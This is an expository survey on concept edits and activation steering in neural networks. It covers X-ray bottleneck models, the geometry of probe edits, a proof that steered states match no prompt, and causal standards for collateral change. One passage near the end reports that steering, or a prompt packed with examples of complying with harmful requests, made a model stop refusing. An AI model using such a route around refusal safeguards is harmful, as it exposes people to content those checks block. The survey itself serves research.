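# Unnatural hidden states and collateral damage from concept edits in neural networks

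## Concept edits in hidden layers and three ways they can go wrong

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. The list that an intermediate layer produces for a given input is the network's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, but researchers can often read from them properties that people have names for, such as whether a bird's wing is red or whether a lung contains fluid. Such a property is a concept, and a concept edit is a change to the hidden state meant to give one or more concepts a chosen value. The later layers then run on the altered numbers as if the network had produced them.

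People use concept edits to correct a network's mistakes and to find out which concepts its answers depend on. Both uses assume that the edited state represents what the editor intended and that later layers can process it correctly. But an edit may produce a hidden state unlike any the network produces by itself, change concepts the editor didn't mean to change, or make the network perform worse.

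### Correcting a finding on a chest X-ray

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) motivate their editing method in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* with the example of a doctor who works with a program that classifies chest X-rays. For their experiments on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, they kept 54,276 images, one per patient. The network's task was to label each image "finding" or "no finding". The concepts were 13 more specific entries from the radiologists' reports, including edema (fluid in the lung tissue), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), fracture and an enlarged heart.

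Suppose the doctor sees edema and the network has missed it. She could override the final label, but Laguna and colleagues want her to be able to correct the one finding she is sure of, because the relation between findings and label may be complicated and she may not know it. The network's later layers can then compute how the correction affects the label.

How hard that is depends on the kind of network, and in a concept bottleneck model it is easy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design, in which a first part g predicts the named concepts from the image and a second part f predicts the label from those concepts alone, giving the output f(g(x)). One of the paper's two tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is a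 flaw in the image, she can overwrite that one number, leave the other nine unchanged, and run f again.

Even here, the edit requires some judgement. In Koh and colleagues' other task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, some versions of f took raw scores as input, and a raw score has no natural value for "true". They therefore set the score to its 95th percentile over the training data for "true" and its 5th for "false". They also overwrote related attributes together, since a person who reports the wing colour settles both "wing is red" and "wing is black".

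They caution that such an edit changes the network's estimate of a concept and has no bearing on what would happen if the concept changed in the patient. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but putting in the true value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is evidence of arthritis.

### Editing a network that has no slot for the concept

A bottleneck model needs concept labels for its training data, which are expensive, and most networks do not have this design. An ordinary X-ray classifier, for example, has no number that stands for edema. One can still train a probe, a small and often linear model that predicts the concept from the hidden state. But Koh and colleagues pointed out that even with a good probe, it is unclear how to modify a hidden state to change only one concept, and many of the later problems follow from this.

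Laguna and colleagues' method has three steps. Using a modest set of images with concept labels, they train a probe q to predict all the concepts from the hidden state z. They then search for a new state z′ that is close to z and from which the probe reads the desired concept values c′. Last, they feed z′ to the remaining layers and take the new output. The ideal in the second step would be the nearest state at which the probe's reading equals c′ exactly. A probe that outputs probabilities never quite reaches 0 or 1, however, and the method settles for a compromise:

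$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, L_c\big(q(\tilde z),\, c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z)$$

The first term, L_c, is the probe loss, which is small when the probe's output for the candidate state agrees with c′. The second term is the candidate's distance from the original state, and the main experiments use Euclidean distance. The positive number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. An optimiser starts at z and takes small steps until the state stops changing.

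A simplified case with one concept, a linear probe whose weight vector has length 1, and squares for both the loss and the distance shows what λ does. The best z′ then leaves a fraction 1/(1+λ) of the original gap between the probe's reading and the desired value. About 83% of the gap remains at λ = 0.2, 56% at 0.8, the default in the experiments, and 24% at 3.2. Raising λ therefore brings the reading closer to the desired value but moves z′ further from the original state. Laguna and colleagues report a visible shift away from the original states on synthetic data when λ goes from 0.2 to 0.4.

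The objective's distance term compares z′ only with z, the state this patient's image produced. It contains no information about where other patients' states lie, so z′ can be close to z without being like a state the network would produce. The objective also uses a full list of target values, c′. When the doctor corrects edema, the usual procedure fills the remaining twelve places with the probe's current readings. The edit therefore targets "edema present, everything else on the list as before", whether or not that combination is common in real chests. Only the distance term limits changes to properties outside the list.

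To measure whether such edits help, Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average drop in task loss after the edit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L_y(\text{label before edit},\, y) - L_y(\text{label after edit},\, y)\,\big]$$

Here y is the true label, and the average runs over patients and over concept values picked by a chosen method, typically setting a random subset to the truth. If the network gave the right label a probability of 0.4 before the edit and 0.7 after it, the usual logarithmic loss falls from 0.92 to 0.36, and that patient contributes 0.56. If the score is low, the network may not rely on the concept, it may already represent the concept so well that a correction adds little, or the probe may be poor, in which case Laguna and colleagues expect the edited states to be spurious. A high score does not rule out a strange hidden state or an altered reading for some other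 finding, because only the final label enters the formula.

Steering applies the same idea to language models, but uses a fixed direction instead of a new search for each input. It adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden states while the model generates text. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), v is the average difference between hidden states for answers that show some behaviour, such as sycophancy, and those for answers that show its opposite.

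### Three failures that can occur separately

A concept edit can go wrong in three ways. First, it can produce an off-distribution state. The hidden states that the unedited network produces on inputs like its training data are its natural states, and an edited state is off-distribution when it lies where natural states are rare or absent. Second, the edit can change a non-target concept, meaning any concept it was not supposed to alter. Third, it can lower general performance, either on the classifier's own task or, in a language model, on abilities unrelated to the edit.

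The second problem, changes in other concepts, needs a qualification because some of those changes are welcome. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) had a radiologist draw up a table of which findings go with which diseases. An enlarged heart is strongly associated with cardiac failure, which is weakly associated with opacities and with disease of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. If a doctor corrects "enlarged heart" from absent to present, a somewhat higher reading for pleural disease may therefore be warranted. Changes that should follow from the edit are intended propagation, and only the others are collateral. It is hard to avoid both collateral changes and unusual combinations, because an edit that holds every correlated finding fixed tends to produce an unusual combination, while an edit that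 yields a usual one tends to move several findings at once.

Simple cases show that each of the failures can occur alone, but writers on the subject often treat them as one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) pictures natural states as filling a thin curved surface, a "manifold", and assumes that the later layers' ability to decode a state never improves, and generally declines, as the state moves away from that surface. The link between leaving the manifold and losing ability is therefore an assumption of the model. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) likewise attributes degraded text under strong steering to states pushed off the manifold. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) instead states the goal of steering entirely in terms of concepts, as changing the target while changing the others as little as possible. The link between unnatural states and damage may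 well hold for large edits, but that is an empirical claim.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and all later layers and probes depend only on the first. In natural states, the second number stays between −1 and 1. An edit gives the first number an ordinary new value but accidentally sets the second to 50. No natural state looks like this, yet the output and every concept reading are the same as if the second number had not changed. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show more generally that if W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh, so adding δ to the state h has no effect on what the layer computes. They call such departures harmless, but note that harm depends on the claim at issue. A researcher who wanted to know what each individual weight contributes could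 still reach a wrong conclusion. They also construct departures that do matter. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, later planted hidden pathways in language models to detect edits that produce the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs don't use.

Collateral change can also occur without the other two problems. A patient has edema but no effusion, and the network has missed the edema. Instead of searching for z′, the doctor's software copies in the hidden state of another patient, who has both. This state is natural, since the network produced it, and the label "finding" is correct. But the record now includes an effusion, or fluid around the lungs, that the first patient does not have. Real edits often cause changes of this broad kind. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were significantly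 coupled, so that steering one shifted the other. Each shift could be collateral or a proper consequence of the steering.

An edit can also reduce performance without causing the other two problems. Suppose a patient has a fracture and no lung lesion, but the network has missed the fracture and registered a lesion. Its label, "finding", is right by luck. When the doctor corrects the lesion, the hidden state becomes that of an ordinary healthy chest. The lesion concept now has its true value and the fracture reading is unchanged, but the label flips to "no finding", which is wrong.

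Published cases are less clear-cut. Koh and colleagues trained one bottleneck model with very little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. The replacement cannot have given any concept a wrong value. But the second part of the model had learned from predicted values, which are distributed differently from true ones, so unfamiliar inputs may have contributed. Raj's results are also hard to interpret. He chose steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, then tested abilities that this limit did not protect. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%. With 64 questions in the mathematics test, only 14 of the 56 comparisons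 showed a clear drop. Text prediction worsened more when the added vector was larger relative to the hidden state. This is equally consistent with unnatural states causing the damage and with the simpler explanation that more steering changes more behaviour.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs can show that if natural states have a certain shape, edits of a certain type must sometimes move states outside it, but not that a particular network's states have that shape or that leaving it does any harm. Researchers can study the shape directly by comparing edited hidden states with natural ones. Alone, these measurements are evidence only about the off-distribution failure, and the two-number example is a reason not to infer damage from an edited state's distance from natural ones. Finding damage requires experiments that follow an unnatural state through the later layers.

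Experiments with labelled concepts usually yield an intervention curve, which plots task accuracy against the number of concepts corrected to their true values. A falling curve is good evidence of a problem. Accuracy can improve while other readings drift, so a rising curve is weaker evidence that the edits are harmless. Correcting every concept also produces a combination of values that belongs to a real example. A counterfactual edit, such as removing a bird's wings, may produce a combination that no real example has, so success at correction may not carry over to it.

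To measure collateral change, researchers need to probe for the non-target concepts before and after the edit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a clinical test of this sort in which age and pathology were so entangled that neither could be suppressed without the other. Such tests cover only labelled concepts, and a probe trained on natural hidden states may give wrong results on an unnatural one. Behavioural audits of language models avoid that problem by examining what the model writes. They can detect unwanted changes in behaviour and lost abilities across a wide range of questions, but outputs alone don't show whether an unnatural hidden state was the cause.

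Experiments that constrain edits to keep hidden states closer to natural ones come closest to testing whether unnaturalness causes collateral damage. If the damage shrinks while the target concept changes as much as it did without the constraint, unnaturalness was probably part of the cause. The change in the target concept must be equal because a constraint that merely weakens the edit will also reduce the damage.

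## Geometric proofs: why an edit along a probe direction leaves the data

A linear probe reads a concept from a hidden state h as w·h + b, where w holds one weight for each number in the state and b is a constant. To raise the reading by c, an editor can add any change δ with w·δ = c, and a hidden state with thousands of numbers allows infinitely many such changes. Laguna and colleagues' method selects a short one, so the outcome depends on how one measures length. The shortest edit in straight-line distance usually moves the state further from natural states than necessary.

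### Two ways to measure the shortest edit

Start with Euclidean distance. For a positive c, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives c = w·δ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, so every suitable δ has a length of at least c/‖w‖. Only a δ that points the same way as w reaches this minimum:

$$\delta_E = \frac{c}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The shortest Euclidean edit therefore runs along the probe's weight vector. For a linear probe of a single concept, the optimum of Laguna and colleagues' objective lies on the same line, because moving perpendicular to that line would add distance without changing the probe's output.

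The covariance matrix Σ of natural states records how much each number in the state varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together. The Mahalanobis length of an edit δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures the edit in units of natural variation. If we picture the data as an ellipsoid, a step of 2 has Mahalanobis length 0.5 along an axis where natural states have a standard deviation of 4, and length 20 along an axis where the standard deviation is 0.1.

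A substitution gives the shortest edit by this measure. Write δ = Σ^{1/2}u, so that the Mahalanobis length of δ equals the Euclidean length of u. The requirement w·δ = c becomes (Σ^{1/2}w)·u = c, which is the first problem again with Σ^{1/2}w in place of w. Its solution is u = cΣ^{1/2}w/(wᵀΣw), and multiplying by Σ^{1/2} gives

$$\delta_M = \frac{c}{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\Sigma w$$

The shortest edit, in Mahalanobis distance, that raises the probe's reading by c runs along Σw instead of w, where w is the probe direction and Σ is the covariance of natural hidden states. Its length is c/√(wᵀΣw), and the denominator is the standard deviation of the probe's reading across natural states. The shortest edit that raises the reading by two standard deviations therefore has a Mahalanobis length of exactly 2.

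The Euclidean edit is never shorter in these units, and it is equally short only when w lies along an axis of the ellipsoid. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes this special case, in which the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to such an axis. Otherwise, the penalty depends on how uneven the variation is. When the largest standard deviation is much larger than the smallest, the Euclidean edit in the worst direction is longer by a factor of about half their ratio. If one axis has 100 times the standard deviation of another, the factor can reach 50. Variation in real hidden states is uneven enough to allow a large penalty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimension below 100 for states with 8,192 numbers.

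Euclidean distance also depends on arbitrary units. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which one coordinate is multiplied by 1,000 and the classifier's weight on it shrinks in proportion. An edit along w then moves mostly along the other coordinates. A network could rescale a neuron this way and divide the next layer's weights on it by 1,000 without changing any output, but its shortest Euclidean edits would change. Mahalanobis length would stay the same, because Σ changes with the units.

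### Probe weights and the direction in which a concept varies

The distinction between w and Σw has a longer history in brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call w a filter, because researchers use it to combine measurements to extract a quantity. They use the term "pattern" for the direction in which the measurements change with that quantity.

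Their simplest example has two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the interference. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). But when the signal rises by 1, only the first sensor's value rises, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second sensor contains no brain signal, and the filter uses it only to cancel the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

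Raising the signal reading by 2 with an edit along the filter means adding (1, −1). The second sensor's value falls by 1, which amounts to a weaker heartbeat. The first sensor's value rises by 1, because the edit adds 2 units of signal and removes 1 unit of heartbeat. An edit along the pattern adds (2, 0) and leaves the heartbeat unchanged. In this case the pattern edit is both more natural and more selective, because the signal and the heartbeat vary independently.

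By Haufe and colleagues' theorem, which covers any linear readout, there is only one way to write every measurement as a multiple of the reading plus a remainder uncorrelated with the reading. For a single reading, the multiples are the entries of Σw/(wᵀΣw). Each entry is an ordinary regression slope, the measurement's covariance with the reading divided by the reading's variance. Σw/(wᵀΣw) is also δ_M with c = 1, so the shortest edit in Mahalanobis distance changes each number in the hidden state by the amount that a linear regression on natural states would predict from the new reading.

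In another of their examples, a filter edit moves a point away from both classes. The classes have average measurements (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), which differ only in the first measurement. Because the noise in the two measurements is correlated, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the second measurement. The edit starts from the average member of the negative class and raises its classifier score to that of the average positive member. The filter edit does this by adding (0.6, 1.2), which gives (−0.9, 1.2). The first measurement is still typical of the negative class, but the second is about three standard deviations from its average in either class. The pattern edit gives (1.5, 0), the average of the positive class, and the classifier scores both points the same.

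Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction to concept directions in hidden layers. For a yes-or-no concept, they take the pattern to be the difference between the average hidden state with the concept and the average without it. Many steering methods add this same vector. It also follows from the formula for Σw when the probe is Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction along which two classes lie furthest apart relative to the spread within them. Let Δμ be the difference between the class averages and Σ_W the covariance within classes. Fisher's direction is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, and for equally common classes, as *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) sets out, the total covariance is Σ_W + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

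$$\Sigma w = \left(1 + \tfrac14\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\right)\Delta\mu$$

The bracket is a positive number, so Σw points along the difference between the class averages. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive the same result for classes of unequal size. In their experiments on three language models, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than probing did. The inverse in Fisher's formula helps explain why probe directions make awkward edits. It puts extra weight on directions in which members of a class vary little, because small differences are most informative there. An edit along w therefore pushes the state in directions where natural states vary least.

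In practice, a probe may not have Fisher's direction. Researchers often have fewer labelled examples than the hidden state has dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker note that a logistic probe can then tend towards a different direction. Any linear probe still has a pattern Σw, which can be estimated without inverting Σ. Mahalanobis length requires the inverse, but with too few examples the estimated Σ has none. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction, so the measured length depends partly on the constant chosen.

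### When realism and selectivity conflict

The heartbeat example was easy because the two quantities were independent. For the harder case, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The probe reads only the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0), and the goal is to raise the probe's reading by 2.

| | Edit along w | Edit along Σw |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the state | (2, 0) | (2, 1.8) |
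| Euclidean length | 2 | 2.69 |
| Mahalanobis length | 4.59 | 2 |
| Change in the second coordinate | 0 | 1.8 |

For this covariance, the squared Mahalanobis length of an edit (a, b) is (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19. The edit (2, 0) has squared length 4/0.19 ≈ 21.05, so its length is about 4.59. The edit (2, 1.8) has squared length 0.76/0.19 = 4, so its length is 2.

If the natural states follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the edit starts from the average state, the lengths determine how often natural states lie that far from the average. About one natural state in seven lies at least as far out as (2, 1.8), compared with about one in 37,000 for (2, 0). In natural states, a high first coordinate nearly always comes with a high second one, but the (2, 0) edit raises only the first.

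Whether the editor should prefer the second edit depends on what the second coordinate represents. If it represents nothing of interest, moving it is harmless. Suppose, though, that the first coordinate represents edema (fluid inside the lungs) and the second represents pleural effusion (fluid around them). When a doctor corrects the edema reading, the edit (2, 1.8) also adds a good deal of effusion, which nothing in the patient's image supports. The edit (2, 0) leaves the effusion reading unchanged but produces a state that the later layers have hardly ever processed. We can't tell from the geometry alone whether the extra effusion is intended propagation or collateral change.

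The same calculation works for any second linear probe, with weights v, that reads another concept. An edit along w changes the second reading by c(v·w)/‖w‖², so it leaves that concept's reading unchanged when v is perpendicular to w. An edit along Σw changes the second reading by c times the covariance of the two readings, divided by the variance of the target reading. This change is zero when the two readings are uncorrelated, whatever the angle between v and w.

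One might hope that a state with thousands of dimensions has room for a third kind of edit that is both short and selective. It doesn't, if the two readings themselves are correlated. Scale each reading to variance 1 and let ρ be their correlation. Any edit that raises one by c and holds the other fixed has a Mahalanobis length of at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

Summarising a state by two readings can't increase an edit's Mahalanobis length, so the full edit is at least as long as the change it makes to the pair, and extra dimensions can't lower this bound. For c = 2, the bound is 2.31 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.59 at 0.9 and 14.2 at 0.99. Moderately correlated concepts can therefore be separated with a short edit, while concepts that nearly always occur together need a very long one. Because the bound uses the correlation between readings, a poor probe can distort it. For example,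 an effusion probe that partly responds to edema will make the two concepts look harder to separate than they are.

How unusual an edited state is depends on its starting point as well as the length of the edit. An edit can even move an unusual state closer to the mean. But when steering adds the same δ to every natural state, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean rises by exactly the squared Mahalanobis length of δ. In the illustration, this average rises from 2 to about 23 for the edit (2, 0), and from 2 to 6 for (2, 1.8). In a state with 4,096 dimensions, the natural average is 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90 for Gaussian data, so an increase of 21 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. An edit can therefore break a strong correlation between two concepts and still pass a test based on the total squared distance.

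All of this treats natural states as one ellipsoid. *WAQS* (2026) points out that when states with and without the concept have different covariances, the appropriate steering direction varies from state to state, and a fixed direction can leave many states far from the cluster they should join. An ellipsoid also describes curved shapes poorly. If natural states lie on a thin, evenly filled ring, the ring's centre is their mean and so has Mahalanobis distance 0, but no natural state is near it.

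### Mixing coordinates from two natural states

Grant and colleagues proved a result about activation patching, in which a researcher copies some of the numbers in one input's hidden state into another's. The result depends on the shape of the data itself and doesn't require its covariance.

Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r with centre k, and let k + u and k + v be two of them. Copying the second coordinate of the second state into the first state gives the mixture k + (u₁, v₂), which is √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre. If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original states lie on the edge of the disc, but the mixture is k + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. This is the greatest distance possible for a mixture, because neither u₁ nor v₂ can exceed r in size.

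This proves that some swaps leave the disc, but reveals little about how many do. If one picks the two states uniformly at random, the mixture falls outside with probability 1/2 − 4/π², about 9.5%. For a thin ring the probability is close to 100%, because a mixture stays on the ring only if u₁² + v₂² equals r². Grant and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee only if a researcher tries every possible swap.

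Their general theorem is that no swap can leave a set if and only if the set contains every combination of the values its members take in each coordinate. If the set contains them all, a swap only produces another of these combinations. Conversely, if no swap can leave the set, any combination can be built within it one coordinate at a time, by starting from a member with the right first value, copying in the second value from a member that has it, and continuing to the last. Each copy is a swap, so the finished combination is in the set.

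A convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, passes this test only if it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes fail. In their main text, Grant and colleagues name axis-aligned boxes as the only exception, which is right for convex shapes, but the theorem also allows a rectangular grid of separate points. Rotating the coordinate axes before swapping can make a tilted box pass, but a disc fails under every rotation.

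If the coordinates carry concepts, a box means that every combination of concept values occurs in natural data. For example, edema must occur with and without effusion, at every level of each. The theorem is therefore an all-or-nothing version of the conflict between realism and selectivity, and it doesn't account for combinations that are possible but rare. A Gaussian distribution gives every region of the plane some probability, so no swap can produce an impossible state. But in the earlier illustration, swapping a coordinate between two random states removes the correlation between the coordinates, and the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean rises from 2 to 10.5.

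### Why steered states match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt would produce a language model's steered hidden state. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to hidden states doesn't reach every state, and "almost surely" means with probability 1 over the model's random initial weights.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts, each producing one hidden state at a given layer and position. Together, those states take up no volume in a continuous space, so intuitively, adding a random vector to one of them has no chance of producing another.

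Real steering vectors aren't random, however, because researchers compute them from the same network they steer. The proof for vectors that are differences between two averages therefore takes more work:

1. Fix two different prompts. Let g be the squared distance between the steered state for one and the natural state for the other, as a function of the network's weights.
2. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh, g is real-analytic, which means that a power series reproduces it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
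3. Find one setting of the weights for which g is above zero. One of Mishra and colleagues' constructions sets almost all the weights to zero, so that the network simply passes on a vector for the token's position, and they then check that the two states differ.
4. It follows that random initial weights produce a match between these two prompts with probability zero. Since there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability of any match is zero as well.

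Mishra and colleagues then cite earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend the conclusion to networks after a finite number of training steps. They also consider a vector chosen deliberately to turn one prompt's state into another's. This works at a single position, but with the same vector the states almost surely differ at the next position.

The proof requires that each of the two averages be taken over a set of at least two prompts. The prompts must also vary in length, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet these conditions. Taken literally, the last condition often fails, because chat formats commonly start every prompt with the same marker. The proof probably still holds, because it uses this condition mainly to rule out the case where all prompts in one set end in the same token and all prompts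 in the other end in a different one.

Exact arithmetic is a more serious assumption. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^32,768 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 2,000 tokens, so some prompts must share a hidden state. The counting argument therefore no longer rules out a prompt that produces a steered state, though this doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounded numbers, though their experimental results held up in a model with 4-bit precision.

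Those experiments used three models of roughly one billion parameters or fewer, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. The SipIt algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that reproduced the hidden state. It recovered the original prompts from natural states but failed at the first token on steered states. When Mishra and colleagues instead accepted the nearest match at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. This suggests that steering had moved the state away from its starting point without bringing it near another prompt's state. However, SipIt searches token by token and only among prompts of the same length, so it could have missed a closer match.

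The theorem shows that a steered state matches no prompt, which is much weaker than showing that it lies far from natural states. The result holds for any nonzero steering strength, including strengths too small to produce a detectable change. Networks with smooth activation functions are continuous, so the effect on the output shrinks towards zero as the strength does. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a negligible edit from one that reduces the output to nonsense. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states come to natural ones for future work.

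Prompts can produce the same behaviour as steering even if no prompt reproduces the steered hidden states. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests into a prompt, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

Distance alone doesn't show whether an edit is harmful. A large distance may be harmless, as with the departures that Grant and colleagues describe, and a small one can still be harmful because two nearby states can lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

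## Causal and statistical analysis: which other concepts should change

To count collateral changes, researchers must first decide which changes should follow from an edit, and they use three standards. Under strict isolation, only the target concept should change. Under the causal standard, the target's effects should also change, but its causes and unrelated concepts should stay the same. Under conditioning, every concept should take its likely value given the new information, regardless of the direction of causation.

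The causal standard comes from Judea Pearl's do-operator. One draws a graph with an arrow from each concept to the concepts it directly affects, deletes the arrows into the edited concept, sets that concept to its new value, and recomputes everything downstream. Because those arrows are deleted, the edit doesn't change the concept's causes.

### Wings and flight

Suppose an animal with wings can fly with probability 0.9 and an animal without wings with probability 0.1, and a photograph gives evidence about flight only by showing whether the animal has wings. Given a photograph of a winged animal, a network wrongly assigns "has wings" a probability of 0.2. Its probability for "can fly" should then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. When someone corrects "has wings" to 1, isolation leaves "can fly" at 0.26, which is consistent only with the old probability of 0.2 for wings. Conditioning raises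 it to 0.9, and so does the causal standard, because wings help to cause flight.

The causal standard and conditioning give different results when someone corrects an effect. Suppose the editor knows that the animal can fly and sets that concept to 1. Conditioning raises the probability of wings from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, by Bayes' rule. Under the do-operator it stays at 0.2, because making an animal fly wouldn't give it wings.

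| Correction | Reading to check | Isolation | Causal standard | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "has wings" set to 1 | can fly | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "can fly" set to 1 | has wings | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

A rise in the wings reading from 0.20 to 0.69 is therefore collateral change under one standard and intended propagation under another. A reading can also change too little. Under the conditioning standard, a flight reading that stays at 0.26 after the wings correction is 0.64 too low, but it would get a perfect score on a test that penalized only changes.

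### Correcting a reading or changing the object

The right standard depends on the purpose of the edit. A correction, like the one for swelling in an arthritic knee, provides evidence about a fixed image. Evidence about an effect is also evidence about its causes, so conditioning is the right standard for corrections.

Someone who asks how a network would classify a robin without wings is asking about a changed robin that still has its feathers and beak. Conditioning on "no wings" would also lower the feathers reading, because most wingless animals have no feathers, and would move the edited state towards that of a mammal. Under the causal standard, the flight reading falls because flight depends on wings, but the feathers reading stays the same. Strict isolation, which changes only the wings reading, suits narrower purposes, such as measuring how much the later layers rely on that reading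 when the flight reading is held fixed.

Published methods don't always use the standard that fits their purpose. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) aims to improve a network's answers through experts' corrections, and argues that knowing a patient smokes should raise the estimated probability of lung cancer. This argument is about evidence, but the method uses the do-operator. If a doctor instead corrected "lung cancer" to true, the probability that the patient smokes should also rise, but the do-operator would leave it unchanged.

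Conditioning must also account for the image the network has already processed. Suppose the severities of edema and effusion have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 across patients, like the two coordinates in the earlier geometric example, and that the image provides a separate measurement of each with an error variance of 0.1. Given the image, the remaining uncertainties about the two findings have a correlation of only 0.31, so a correction that raises edema by 2 should raise effusion by about 0.6. The shortest edit in Mahalanobis distance would raise effusion by 1.8, because it uses the correlation across patients and ignores the evidence about effusion in this patient's image.

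How much a correction to one concept should change another depends on the correlation between the network's errors on the same image. If a dark patch on the X-ray made the network miss both edema and effusion, correcting one should considerably change its estimate of the other. But if the lower edge of the lung is clearly visible and free of fluid, correcting edema should hardly change the estimate for effusion, even if the two often occur together.

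### An editing objective that holds other readings still

Overwriting one concept in a standard bottleneck model leaves the other concepts unchanged. Laguna and colleagues' method also tends to hold them fixed, because its target list c′ normally repeats the probe's current readings for the unedited concepts. In the wings example, the list becomes (1, 0.26). With the usual logarithmic loss, the flight term is smallest when the reading is exactly 0.26, so at the start it doesn't push the reading up or down. If the wings edit also raises the flight reading, the term pushes it back down. A flight reading of 0.9 would add 1.16 to the probe loss, a large penalty given that fully correcting wings reduces the loss by only 1.61.

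The formula doesn't require changing one concept in isolation. Laguna and colleagues allow c′ to express the editor's beliefs and to depend on the image and the current predictions. If an editor entered (1, 0.9), the same loss would raise the flight reading. But to know that 0.9 is the right number, the editor needs a model of how the concepts depend on one another.

### Models that update the remaining concepts

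In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed an autoregressive concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts in a fixed order. A separate small network predicts each concept from the image and all earlier concepts, so correcting one concept directly changes the predictions for later ones. To update earlier concepts, the model uses importance sampling. It draws many complete lists of concepts and gives more weight to those that made the corrected value likely. For example, if wings come first in the order and flight is corrected to 1, the 20% of lists that contain wings might get weight 0.9 and the other 80% weight 0.1. The weighted share with wings is then 0.69, which matches Bayes' rule, so the order of the concepts needn't be causal.

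Drawing the lists is slow. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) compared several designs on photographs of birds, and the autoregressive one took 15 times as long as a standard bottleneck model to process the test set. The paper's own alternative took no longer than the standard model. Its starting example is similar to the wings example. When a user tells the network that a warbler's main colour is yellow, the estimate for a yellow crown should rise too.

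Their network predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the concepts' logits, where a logit is the logarithm of the odds. When a user sets concept i to a new logit η′, the mean of every other concept j moves to

$$\bar\mu_j = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta_i' - \mu_i)$$

The fraction is a regression slope, as in the formula for the shortest Mahalanobis edit, but Σ now describes uncertainty about one image instead of variation across images. Suppose a correction raises the probability of wings from 0.2 to 0.95, an increase of 4.33 in the logit. With a slope of 0.75, the flight logit rises by 3.25, which raises the probability of flight from 0.26 to 0.90.

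The size of the update depends on the choice of η′. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that Koh and colleagues' percentile rule can move correlated concepts in the wrong direction, because it lowers the logit of a true concept whose prediction was already above the 95th percentile. They instead choose the η′ that makes the user's answer most likely within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. This region limits the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift. For a single concept, their method gives a shift of 2.58 standard deviations toward the user's answer.

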